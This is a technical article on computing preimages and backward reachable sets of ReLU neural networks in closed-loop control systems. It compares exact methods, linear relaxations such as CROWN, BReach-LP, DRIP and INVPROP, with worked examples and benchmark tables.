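*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, from March 2026, uses this description to compute exact sets in both directions. It relies on the graph of a single ReLU, which is the set of pairs (v, relu(v)) for v between known bounds. If the bounds have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and the graph is one line segment. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive, the neuron is undecided, and its graph has two segments with a binary variable that selects between them.

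Passing D through the network in this way gives a hybrid zonotope containing all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in D. To find the preimage of U, the algorithm keeps the pairs whose second entry lies in U, then discards that entry. Both operations only add or delete rows and columns in the matrices. Each undecided ReLU adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of undecided neurons.

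The small network shows that this description is exact but not minimal. Over D = [−3, 3], both pre-activation values range from −3 to 3, so both neurons are undecided. The construction describes the preimage with ten continuous variables, two binary variables and seven equations, although one continuous and one binary variable would be enough.

Even with the shorter description, checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty or intersects the initial set I requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which in the worst case has to consider exponentially many settings of the binary variables. The number of undecided neurons therefore limits the method. The paper bounds each neuron's input with CROWN, a fast bound propagation method. Loose bounds may leave more neurons undecided, but the set remains exact.

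The paper's experiment uses two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. The dynamics model has 4 memory units and the controller has 8. Starting from a small box of initial states, the forward analysis left 3, 5, 6 and 9 ReLUs undecided for the states at time steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. The nine binary variables at step 5 allow at most 2⁹ = 512 convex pieces, which a solver can handle easily. If too many ReLUs are undecided, the method can keep a chosen number of them exact and replace the others with a convex relaxation, which gives an outer approximation.

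These small counts depend on the small initial box. A backward analysis usually has to start from the whole domain, where more neurons are likely to be undecided. The paper therefore recommends forward analysis for a plain safety check. If that check fails, it uses the backward set to describe every initial state in the box that leads to the unsafe region, along with the resulting trajectories. The backward set also assumes that the networks' memory starts at zero, so it does not cover a system already in motion whose networks hold other memory values.

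### How the cost grows with the network

How far exact methods can go depends on whether the goal is to decide if D contains any state that the network maps into U or to find all such states.

Deciding whether such a state exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to check, because given the right on/off pattern, a single linear program confirms that an unsafe state with this pattern exists. For hardness, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that formal verification of neural networks is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer the question for every network in time polynomial in its size.

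Clement and colleagues cite another earlier result showing that computing the whole preimage is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that count solutions, and experts believe its hardest members are harder than problems that only ask whether a solution exists. Forets and Schilling give an upper bound on the number of polyhedra that grows as 2ᵏⁿ for a network with k layers of n neurons each.

Clement and colleagues train a neural network to certify that a controlled system stays safe, and they need examples of states where the certificate is wrong. They use a randomised method to find boxes intended to cover a chosen share of these states, such as 95%, with a stated level of confidence, rather than computing the exact set. They use the boxes only to collect training examples, and a mixed-integer solver provides the final proof.

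These hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier. Vincent and Schwager report that the number of patterns that actually occur is closer to Nⁿ than to 2ᴺ, where N is the number of hidden neurons and n is now the number of inputs. Their own networks with two inputs had even fewer regions:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Nⁿ | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
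| Random example | 20 | 400 | 166 |
| Van der Pol model, 1 step | 40 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Van der Pol model, 10 steps | 400 | 160,000 | 33,946 |
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 600 | 360,000 | 2,781 |

Nⁿ grows polynomially with the number of neurons N but exponentially with the number of state variables n. A model with 100 neurons and six state variables would have about 10¹² regions by this estimate. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, RPM would need about ten years at the pendulum computation's speed of 0.03 seconds per region. Larger networks also take longer per region, because each neuron adds an inequality to check. The 93,298 regions of the aircraft taxiing loop took 44 hours on a desktop computer, or about 1.7 seconds each.

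Exact preimages are therefore practical for learned models with two or three state variables and up to a few hundred neurons. Beyond that, exact computation succeeds only if the network has few regions in D or few undecided neurons. Forets and Schilling found that replacing the exact ReLU step with an interval approximation made the computation about 100 times faster even on a network with two neurons per layer, although the result was coarser. For that test they used leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, to keep the preimage bounded.

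### Models designed for exact preimages

An engineer who has not yet trained a model could choose one whose preimages are easy to write down. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, proposed such a design in September 2026 under the name TRIO. Its functions have the form

F(x) = min over r = 1, …, Q of [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))], with dᵣ(x) = √((x − cᵣ)ᵀAᵣ(x − cᵣ)).

Each of the Q components has a centre cᵣ and a positive definite matrix Aᵣ, which together define a stretched distance dᵣ from the centre. A function φᵣ, which may be a neural network, maps this distance to a value. It must be continuous, equal zero at zero distance, and increase strictly and without limit. Ordinary regression fits all of these parameters together.

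The minimum F(x) is at most g exactly when at least one component is at most g. Since φᵣ is increasing, component r is at most g exactly when dᵣ(x) is at most the radius Rᵣ = φᵣ⁻¹(g − βᵣ). The set of inputs with F(x) ≤ g is therefore a union of at most Q ellipsoids, one for each component with βᵣ ≤ g, cut off at the edge of the domain. However complicated φᵣ is, computing the preimage only requires finding one number Rᵣ for each component.

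The running example fits this form. The condition |x| − 1.5 ≥ 1.25 is the same as 1.5 − |x| ≤ −1.25, and on D the function 1.5 − |x| equals the smaller of −1.5 + |x − 3| and −1.5 + |x + 3|. The centres are 3 and −3, and both radii are −1.25 + 1.5 = 0.25. The exact preimage of U is the part of the intervals [2.75, 3.25] and [−3.25, −2.75] that lies in D.

TRIO covers only functions with a single number as output, and in this form it gives preimages only of sets (−∞, g]. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that a TRIO function with enough components can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain arbitrarily closely, though it may need many. For functions with bounded slope, they show that the error shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/n), where Q is the number of components and n the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error with six state variables takes 64 times as many components.

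In a test on a standard two-dimensional function, TRIO produced its preimage in 0.01 seconds. The overlap with the true preimage (intersection area divided by union area) was 0.96. Hess and Feuerriegel also trained an ordinary network and approximated its preimage with PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP, which reached an overlap of 0.80 after 228 seconds. The speeds are not directly comparable, because PREMAP2 analyses a network that was not designed for preimage computation. On a family of increasingly oscillating functions, TRIO's overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.84. TRIO computes the preimages of the learned function exactly, so the shortfall comes entirely from errors in that function.

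A learned dynamics model predicts several state variables, so it does not fit this form directly. An engineer could train F to approximate a score, the largest entry of Hf(x) + d, which is at most zero exactly when f(x) lies in U. The ellipsoids for F(x) ≤ 0 would then approximate the preimage of U under f. To get a sound outer approximation, the engineer would have to prove with a verifier that F and the score differ by at most some ε everywhere in D, then use the ellipsoids for F(x) ≤ ε. Each F works for only one unsafe region. It also does not predict the next state, so each additional step backward would need another trained function with its own error bound.

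## Enclosing the preimage with linear relaxations

When computing an exact preimage takes too much computation, a linear relaxation gives a faster approximation. It replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. Linear programs, or just matrix products, can then enclose the preimage. The methods below all give outer approximations.

### Two meanings of "backward"

Backward reachability goes backward in time, from a set of states to the states that precede it, while CROWN, the bound propagation method behind most of these algorithms, goes backward through the layers of a network. CROWN starts from a quantity at the output, such as 1.25 − y, and rewrites it in terms of the last hidden layer, then the layer before that, until only the input x is left. This pass stays within one time step, and forward reachability methods also use it to bound where a system can go. In *DRIP*, Everett,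 Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) warn against confusing the two backward directions.

CROWN carries a linear expression through the network without splitting it, whereas the exact layer-by-layer method splits its set at every ReLU. However, CROWN's result holds only over an input region that the analyst has to choose beforehand.

### The triangle and the CROWN lines

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation value v lies between l and u, and let z = relu(v). Only an undecided neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The triangle relaxation replaces its relu with three inequalities:

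z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

When a relu's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the neuron is undecided, and the convex hull of its graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves. Three linear inequalities describe the triangle, so using one for every undecided neuron turns the whole network into a set of linear constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the resulting linear program as relatively easy to solve in practice.

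The triangle is tallest at v = 0, where the relu returns 0 but the upper edge reaches −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1.5 for a neuron that ranges from −3 to 3 and 0.15 for one that ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so the error shrinks in proportion to the range.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses only one line above the relu and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is αv, with α anywhere between 0 and 1. A common rule sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, forced both lines to have the same slope. Letting the slopes differ improved the certified bounds by up to 26% in the paper's experiments.

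CROWN finds a lower bound on a weighted sum of a layer's outputs by replacing each output z with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative. The result is linear in the pre-activation values, and so in the outputs of the previous layer, where the procedure repeats. At the input, this gives a linear function Mx + n that lies below the chosen output quantity everywhere in the region. Running the same pass on the earlier part of the network gives l and u for each neuron. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, Zhang and colleagues obtained certified bounds in about a minute on one processor core.

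For the small network f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − 1.5 over D = [−3, 3], the input to each relu ranges from −3 to 3. The upper lines (x + 3)/2 and (3 − x)/2 add up to 3, so f(x) ≤ 1.5. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound is f(x) ≥ −1.5. These bounds are the exact maximum and minimum of f on D, so no forward analysis could give a tighter range.

The same bounds do not narrow down the preimage of U = [1.25, 1.5]. They allow an output of 1.5 for every x in D, so the enclosure is all of [−3, 3]. The triangles are tighter than the CROWN lines, since they allow only outputs between |x| − 1.5 and 1.5, but this range still includes 1.5 for every x in D, so the enclosure does not change.

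A more refined relaxation would not help either. Relaxing neurons one at a time usually loses precision because it ignores dependencies between neurons in the same layer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) mentions a method, k-ReLU, that accounts for these dependencies. In this example, though, the triangles already produce the convex hull of the graph of f. Any convex set that contains the graph also contains the line segment from (−3, 1.5) to (3, 1.5), and the output along this segment is always in U. As noted earlier, the smallest interval that contains both pieces of the preimage is the whole domain.

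### BReach-LP

The bounds above needed a region of inputs. For a neural feedback loop x' = Ax + Bπ(x) + c, the limits on the action can supply one. BReach-LP, the algorithm in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, uses these limits to enclose the one-step preimage in a box:

1. Ignore the network. For each state coordinate, solve two linear programs that minimise and maximise it over all pairs (x, u) with u in V and Ax + Bu + c in U. This gives a box R around the backreachable set.
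2. Run CROWN on the policy over R. This gives linear bounds Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + γ that hold for every x in R.
3. For each coordinate, solve two linear programs again. Now x must lie in R, u must lie between the two bounds, and Ax + Bu + c must lie in U.

If the policy takes a state x into U, then x and u = π(x) satisfy the constraints in steps 1 and 3, so neither box can exclude x.

The paper's main test system is the double integrator, a point on a line with position q, velocity w and acceleration u as its action. With a time step of one second, q' = q + w + 0.5u and w' = w + u. The example here uses the obstacle from Kotha and colleagues, with positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, and u ranges from −1 to 1.

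Step 1 gives velocities from −1.25 to 1.25 and positions from 3.75 to 5.75. This box has an area of 5, which is 20 times the area of the obstacle. Suppose CROWN then bounds the policy to within 0.1 of −0.5w everywhere in the box. Step 3 narrows the velocities to [−0.7, 0.7] and the positions to [4.025, 5.475], which reduces the area to 2.03.

If the policy is exactly u = −0.5w, the true preimage is a slanted parallelogram with area 0.5, and the smallest upright box around it has area 1.25. So the excess comes partly from relaxing the policy and partly from describing a slanted set with an upright box. Rober and colleagues identify the same two sources of error for linear systems.

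To go back another step, BReach-LP uses the box it has just computed as the next target, so errors accumulate. ReBReach-LP adds a second pass that relaxes the policy again over the computed boxes, which are smaller than the backreachable ones. This pass also requires each trajectory to pass through the later boxes on its way to U, which amounts to solving several steps jointly.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* compares the two on a double integrator controlled by a policy with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The error is the excess area of the last box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set.

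| Algorithm | Error at the last step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 21.96 | 1.35 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.74 | 3.38 s |

The BReach-LP box is thus about 23 times too large. The true set was estimated from simulations, and a box around sampled points can only be too small, so the errors may be slightly overstated.

A larger test by Rober and colleagues uses a quadrotor modeled as three double integrators, one for each direction of motion, with six state variables. Its policy has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and steers around a box-shaped obstacle. Relaxing the policy over the whole backreachable box gave bounds far too loose to prove safety. With an even grid, they needed at least five parts per coordinate, or 15,625 cells, and had to relax the policy separately in each cell.

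### Nonlinear dynamics and mixed-integer programs

Linear programs can't represent dynamics that contain products or sines. Rober and colleagues handle such systems with an algorithm called BReach-MILP, which has a variant that solves several steps jointly. Akinwande and colleagues use it as their baseline and call it HyBReach-MILP.

The method first encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds over the whole operating domain. From these bounds and the control limits, it computes a box around the backreachable set. It then recomputes the bounds over this smaller box, where they are tighter. The policy must be a network with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. The method encodes the policy exactly, using binary variables for the undecided neurons. It then solves the resulting mixed-integer linear program twice per state coordinate to find a box around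 the preimage.

The network no longer contributes any error, so the remaining error comes from the bounds on the dynamics and the use of boxes. Each linear program becomes a mixed-integer one, which requires more computation.

The enclosures also revealed a fault in the policy of a simulated ground robot. The policy outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, and both ends of this range point right. The desired heading is near 0 just above the horizontal axis through the obstacle and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output π, which points left. To the right of the obstacle, this heading sends the robot into the obstacle. Robots in the test started on the left, and the analysis certified them as safe. Rober and colleagues point out that if headings had ranged from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left, where the robots started.

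### Why the starting region matters so much

A backward analysis needs a region that contains the preimage before it has computed it. If the region is large, most neurons are undecided, their triangle relaxations are wide, and the enclosure is also large.

Control limits reduce this problem for neural feedback loops. In the double integrator, the velocity can change by at most 1 in a step, so every predecessor of the obstacle lies close to it. Even so, the backreachable set is often much larger than the true preimage, which Everett and colleagues identify as a major cause of loose results.

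A learned model x' = f(x) has no such limits, so the first region is D itself. The same holds if the action u is also an input, because limits on u don't constrain x until the analyst has relaxed f over all of D.

Models that predict the change of state partly avoid this problem. If x' = x + Δt · N(x), then x = x' − Δt · N(x), so a predecessor of U can be no further from U than Δt times the largest output of N. If the time step is 0.1 and CROWN bounds each output by 5 in absolute value, every predecessor lies within 0.5 of U in each coordinate. CROWN still has to bound N over all of D, but even a loose bound becomes useful after multiplication by a small time step. INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, instead uses the inequalities that define U when computing bounds on the neurons.

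### DRIP: using each enclosure as the next region

An enclosure contains the preimage and is usually smaller than the region the analyst started with. DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes) therefore runs the relaxation again over the enclosure, and repeats this as often as the analyst likes.

DRIP also differs from BReach-LP in what it relaxes. It runs CROWN on the entire step from x to x', dynamics included, which suits a learned model because there is nothing else to relax. Let U be the set Hy + d ≤ 0 and let P be the current region. CROWN gives a matrix M and a vector n such that Mx + n ≤ Hf(x) for every x in P. If f(x) lies in U, then Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, and so

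Mx + n + d ≤ 0.

Every state in the preimage satisfies these inequalities, so adding them to those of P shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged, without removing any state of the preimage. The update itself needs no linear programs, and the new region is a polytope whose faces need not be parallel to the coordinate axes.

Suppose the operating domain of the small network were [−2.7, 3]. It then contains only the right-hand piece of the preimage, [2.75, 3]. For this network, the upper lines add up to the straight line between the values of f at the two ends of the region, which gives the following passes:

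| Pass | Region at the start | Upper bound on f(x) at the two ends | Region after requiring f(x) ≥ 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2.7, 3] | 1.2 and 1.5 | [−1.75, 3] |
| 2 | [−1.75, 3] | 0.25 and 1.5 | [2.05, 3] |
| 3 | [2.05, 3] | 0.55 and 1.5 | [2.75, 3] |

The first pass removes less than a fifth of the domain. But moving the left end to −1.75 lowers the bound there from 1.2 to 0.25, so the second pass removes much more. By the third pass both neurons are decided, so the bound and the result are exact.

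With the original domain [−3, 3], the upper bound is 1.5 everywhere and the first pass returns [−3, 3]. Every later pass starts from the same region and returns it again. Refinement works in the other case only because the domain leaves out the left-hand piece. A loop that keeps one convex region can never remove the gap between two pieces of a preimage.

CROWN usually works over boxes, and enclosing a slanted polytope in a box would lose some of the gain. DRIP avoids this by writing each point of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The matrix of corners then becomes an extra linear layer at the front of the network, and the weights become its inputs.

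Everett and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, on the same double integrator and policy:

- With boxes and linear programs, as in BReach-LP, repeating the relaxation helped, but more than five passes brought no further gain.
- With polytopes as the enclosures, five passes gave almost exact results for the first three steps back in time.
- With polytopes as the relaxation regions too, the last two steps also became much tighter.

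The full method reduced BReach-LP's error by a factor of 371 at a similar running time, about 0.3 seconds. For a ground robot with a policy of two hidden layers of ten neurons, 15 passes produced an enclosure that lies entirely inside the obstacle. Any robot that will be in the obstacle at the next step must therefore already be in it, so a robot that starts outside can never enter.

Both test systems have only two state variables, and computing time may rise quickly with more. Each pass adds as many inequalities as U has. Finding the corners from the inequalities can be slow, because with six state variables the number of corners can grow with the cube of the number of inequalities. The DRIP-HPoly variant skips this step and relaxes over a surrounding box, which is looser.

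For learned dynamics models, the starting region is crucial. DRIP's published algorithm starts from a backreachable set that it computes from control limits, although Akinwande and colleagues credit DRIP with removing the need for those limits. But the proof works for any starting region that contains the preimage, so an analyst can start from D without losing soundness. The experiments don't show how well the loop recovers from such a poor starting region.

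### DRiPy: refinement with mixed-integer programs

Akinwande and colleagues extended the refinement loop to nonlinear dynamics in an algorithm called DRiPy. It starts from D and needs no control limits. Each pass builds piecewise-linear enclosures of the dynamics over the current region and encodes the ReLU policy as a mixed-integer program. It then minimises and maximises each state coordinate subject to the next state lying in the target. The resulting box becomes the next region, over which the enclosures are tighter. Unlike DRIP, DRiPy keeps only boxes. In the experiments, the loop stops when a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten passes.

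They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP on three simulated systems, each with policies of three sizes:

- TORA is an actuated cart with four state variables. Its policies have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons.
- Unicycle is a simple car with four state variables. Its policies have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.
- Attitude is a rotating aircraft with six state variables. Its policies have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons.

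The table gives the volume of the outer approximation after five steps back, with the computing time in brackets. Smaller volumes are better.

| System and layer width | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 50 | 0.144 (1.1 s) | 0.167 (1.6 s) | 0.0416 (5.2 s) |
| TORA, 100 | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.0411 (5.2 s) |
| TORA, 200 | 0.144 (1.4 s) | 0.166 (2.5 s) | 0.0416 (6.7 s) |
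| Unicycle, 250 | 1,840 (5,501 s) | 151 (61 s) | 40 (1,898 s) |
| Unicycle, 500 | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Unicycle, 1,000 | 1,820 (4,740 s) | 151 (101 s) | 42 (1,611 s) |
| Attitude, 32 | 373,000 (1,872 s) | 25,700 (78 s) | 125 (1,166 s) |
| Attitude, 64 | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |
| Attitude, 128 | 373,000 (2,257 s) | 25,700 (146 s) | 125 (627 s) |

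On TORA, the easiest system, DRiPy is slower than HyBReach-MILP in every row. Without refinement, its enclosure also has a volume 13% to 16% larger than that of HyBReach-MILP, which uses more precise piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics. Refinement makes DRiPy's enclosure about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's, but takes four to five times as long.

On the two harder systems, DRiPy does better on both measures. Refinement helps most on Attitude, where it shrinks DRiPy's own enclosure by a factor of about 200. The operating domain there has a volume of about 593,000. The HyBReach-MILP enclosure has 63% of that volume, so it rules out very little, while DRiPy's refined enclosure has 0.02%.

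The size of the advantage depends partly on the test conditions. Each solver call was limited to 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often reached that limit, in which case the solver returns a valid bound that is looser than the best possible one. HyBReach-MILP also needs control limits, which the experimenters had to find by a parameter search, and on Attitude they gave it a coarser approximation of the dynamics because it otherwise timed out. With more time, its volumes could only have improved. The comparison also omits the volumes of the true sets, so it doesn't show how loose the better method still is.

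Part of DRiPy's advantage would disappear for a learned dynamics model built from relus. Its repeated passes help mainly because the enclosures of the nonlinear dynamics tighten as the region shrinks. A relu model needs no such enclosures, since a mixed-integer program can encode f exactly over any region. If the solver finishes, it finds the smallest box around the one-step preimage in a single pass. Shrinking the region beforehand would still save time, because it leaves fewer undecided neurons. An analyst could therefore run DRIP's fast linear passes from D first and solve the mixed-integer program only over what remains, though none of these experiments includes this combination on a learned dynamics model. In the small network, the smallest box around the preimage is already [−3, 3], so even an exact solver would exclude nothing until the analyst divides the domain.

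## Feeding the unsafe region into the bound computation

DRIP applies the unsafe region U only at the end of each pass, after CROWN has bounded the neurons. INVPROP (Inverse Propagation) uses the inequalities that define U while it computes the neuron bounds. It needs neither limits on an action nor a linear programming solver.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the gain with the network relu(x) + relu(x + 1), the domain [−2, 2] and the target outputs [1, 1.02]. The first neuron's pre-activation value is x. The domain alone limits x to [−2, 2]. The target alone limits it to at most 1.02, because both terms are nonnegative and their sum is at most 1.02. Intersecting these two ranges gives [−2, 1.02]. Using both constraints at once gives the true range, [0, 0.01], because a negative x produces an output below 1, and a nonnegative x produces 2x + 1, which is at most 1.02 only when x ≤ 0.01. The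 intersection is about 300 times wider than the true range.

### The convex hull, one direction at a time

INVPROP encloses the preimage in an intersection of half-spaces. For a direction c, let

m(c) = min cᵀx over all x in D with f(x) in U.

Every state in the preimage satisfies cᵀx ≥ m(c). The intersection of these half-spaces over all directions is the convex hull of the preimage, the smallest convex set that contains it. An algorithm can use only finitely many directions, so it computes a somewhat larger set. It can also replace m(c) with any lower bound, because this only moves the half-space's boundary outward. Two directions per state variable give a box, and more directions give a closer fit.

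A mixed-integer program can compute m(c) exactly, but it may take too long. Replacing the undecided relus with triangle relaxations turns the problem into a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on m(c). Solving one such program takes little compute, but tightening every neuron's bounds requires solving two per neuron, several times over, which Kotha and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. They therefore work with the linear program's Lagrangian dual, in which constraints become penalty terms with adjustable weights.

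Let U be the set Hy + d ≤ 0, and choose a weight of at least zero for each of its inequalities. These weights form the vector γ. If x lies in the preimage, every entry of Hf(x) + d is at most zero, so

cᵀx ≥ cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d).

The right-hand side no longer has a constraint on the output, so CROWN can bound it over all of D. Its usual pass through the layers bounds γᵀ(Hf(x) + d) from below by a linear function of x, using the lower line αv (with α between 0 and 1) or the triangle's upper edge for each undecided relu. INVPROP adds cᵀx and minimises the sum over the box D by setting each coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if the coefficient is negative.

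The result, g(α, γ), is a valid lower bound on m(c) for every permitted α and γ. The slopes α set the line that bounds each ReLU from below, and γ weights the inequalities that define U. With γ = 0 the unsafe region has no effect, and the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation. INVPROP raises g by gradient ascent and can stop at any time with a sound bound. The best α and γ give the optimum of the linear program.

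### A worked bound

Take the small network f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − 1.5 on D = [−3, 3], with the target f(x) ≤ −1.25. This is the same as |x| ≤ 0.25, so the preimage is [−0.25, 0.25]. To find a lower bound on x, set c = 1. The expression to bound is

x + γ(relu(x) + relu(−x) − 0.25).

Both relus have the nonnegative weight γ, so both get lower lines, α₁x and −α₂x. This leaves

(1 + γ(α₁ − α₂))x − 0.25γ.

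With slopes α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, it becomes (1 − γ)x − 0.25γ, and its minimum over D depends on γ:

| γ | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1.625 |
| 1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −3.5 |

All four bounds are valid, but only the one at γ = 1 is exact. There, x cancels out of the expression, so the width of D does not affect the bound. Swapping the slopes gives the matching upper bound of 0.25, so the enclosure is exact.

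The slopes matter as much as γ. If both are 0, the bound is −3 − 0.25γ, which no γ can improve. The common CROWN rule from the previous section sets both slopes to 0 here, because each neuron ranges from −3 to 3. With that rule, DRIP would get only f(x) ≥ −1.5, so it would exclude nothing and start its next pass from the same region. INVPROP avoids this by choosing separate slopes for each bound it computes.

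Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best values, though. At γ = 0 with both slopes at 0.5, the bound is −3, and no small change to γ or the slopes raises it. Kotha and colleagues start with every slope at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025, which is close to that point. If the search ends there, it returns a sound but useless bound, whereas a linear programming solver would find −0.25 directly.

### Why every layer needs several rounds

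In forward verification, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so a single pass from input to output is enough. With a constraint on the output, the bounds also depend on how tightly the method relaxes the later layers. Those relaxations depend on the later neurons' bounds, which depend on the earlier neurons' bounds, so no ordering of the layers determines all the bounds in one pass.

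INVPROP starts with forward bounds that take little compute, then works from the last hidden layer back to the input, improving every neuron's lower and upper bounds using the tightest values found so far. It repeats this until the half-spaces stop improving. The neuron bounds don't depend on the half-space direction c, so all directions share them, and adding a half-space takes little extra compute.

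The network relu(x) + relu(x + 1) illustrates the effect. The table gives the bounds on x from solving the triangle relaxation to optimality in each round.

| Round | Bounds on x before | Bounds on x after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−1.2, 0.01] |
| 2 | [−1.2, 0.01] | [−0.0137, 0.01] |
| 3 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | [−0.0041, 0.01] |

In round 1, the upper edges of the two triangles add up to 1.25(x + 2). This sum must be at least 1, so x ≥ −1.2. The new bounds make the triangles much smaller, and the same argument in round 2 raises the lower bound on x almost to 0. By round 3, the second neuron is always on. Each later round more than halves the remaining distance to the true lower bound of 0.

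Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tightening on the double integrator, going ten steps back from the obstacle. The tightening reduced the combined width of the bounds in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the enclosure by four.

Applying the output constraint makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the network's depth, rather than linearly as in ordinary forward verification. One suggestion for deep networks is to apply the constraint only to layers near the output.

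### Results on two control systems

Both control tests come from Rober and colleagues and use known linear dynamics with a trained policy, so they don't show how INVPROP performs on a learned dynamics model. Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP on the double integrator, ten steps back. The volume ratio is relative to the true preimage, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Volume ratio | Time |
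|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, with splitting | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| INVPROP, without splitting | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

On the quadrotor with six state variables, they enclosed only the three position coordinates in a box.

| Method | Volume of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, without splitting | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP, 15,625 cells | 0.064 | 662 s |
| INVPROP, without splitting | 0.0000249 | 214 s |

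By these figures, INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller than the best ReBReach-LP box, and the computation is 3.1 times faster. The paper's text gives 257 and 3.29 instead, so at least one set of numbers contains an error. There is no estimate of the true volume, so it is unknown how much of INVPROP's box is excess.

Several differences between the methods affect the double integrator comparison. INVPROP used 40 half-planes, at angles 9° apart, while ReBReach-LP produces upright boxes. Dividing by the true volume penalises a method for using boxes, unlike the error measure of Rober and colleagues, which compares against the smallest box around the true set. In the one-step example from the previous section, even the best box had 2.5 times the area of the slanted true set. INVPROP also keeps the original obstacle as its target through all ten steps, whereas ReBReach-LP works back through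 a chain of boxes. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the output constraint. The quadrotor test removes the difference in shape, because both methods produce boxes there.

Kotha and colleagues left DRIP, the strongest competitor, out of both tests because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. They say preliminary experiments also favoured INVPROP, but they give no numbers.

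Part of the difference in speed may also come from the implementation, because *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* solves its linear programs through cvxpy, a general-purpose Python package that adds overhead to each program. The control tests ran on a server with two Xeon processors and no graphics processor (GPU) listed, so the times reported for them are not evidence for the GPU acceleration that the paper advertises.

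### Use in a general verifier, and successors

Kotha and colleagues also built INVPROP into α,β-CROWN, a leading open verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The verifier usually answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether any small change to an image alters a classifier's decision. The inputs that violate the property being checked form a preimage, so the property holds if that preimage is empty. INVPROP can prove that it is empty by moving a bound past the edge of the domain. For example, the small network never reaches f(x) ≤ −1.6. With both slopes at 0, the lower bound on x for this target is −3 + 0.1γ. Once γ exceeds 60, the bound is above 3, the largest value in D, so the preimage is empty.

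On 200 robustness questions about four networks that classify handwritten digits, adding INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. The average time fell on three networks and rose on the fourth. For an image-processing network with 167,000 neurons, it raised the number from 48 to 54 on the 116 questions the verifier could not settle immediately. There, the output constraint tightened bounds only in the last two intermediate layers.

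Later work has mostly looked for ways to use the same information with less computation. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers usually compute the hidden neurons' bounds only once, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by orders of magnitude. Their method, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. If CROWN gives the bound f(x) ≥ aᵀx + b, then every input with f(x) ≤ 0 satisfies aᵀx + b ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping uses this inequality to shrink the input box with a simple formula, then re-evaluates the stored neuron bounds over the smaller box. Complete clipping uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons directly. With one inequality, each bound requires optimizing a single dual variable, which the method does exactly by sorting. With several inequalities, it optimizes one dual variable at a time.

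On proofs that a neural controller keeps a two-dimensional quadrotor stable, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region to certify was larger, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but its extra work increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. These experiments measure how quickly a verifier finishes, not how tightly it encloses a preimage.

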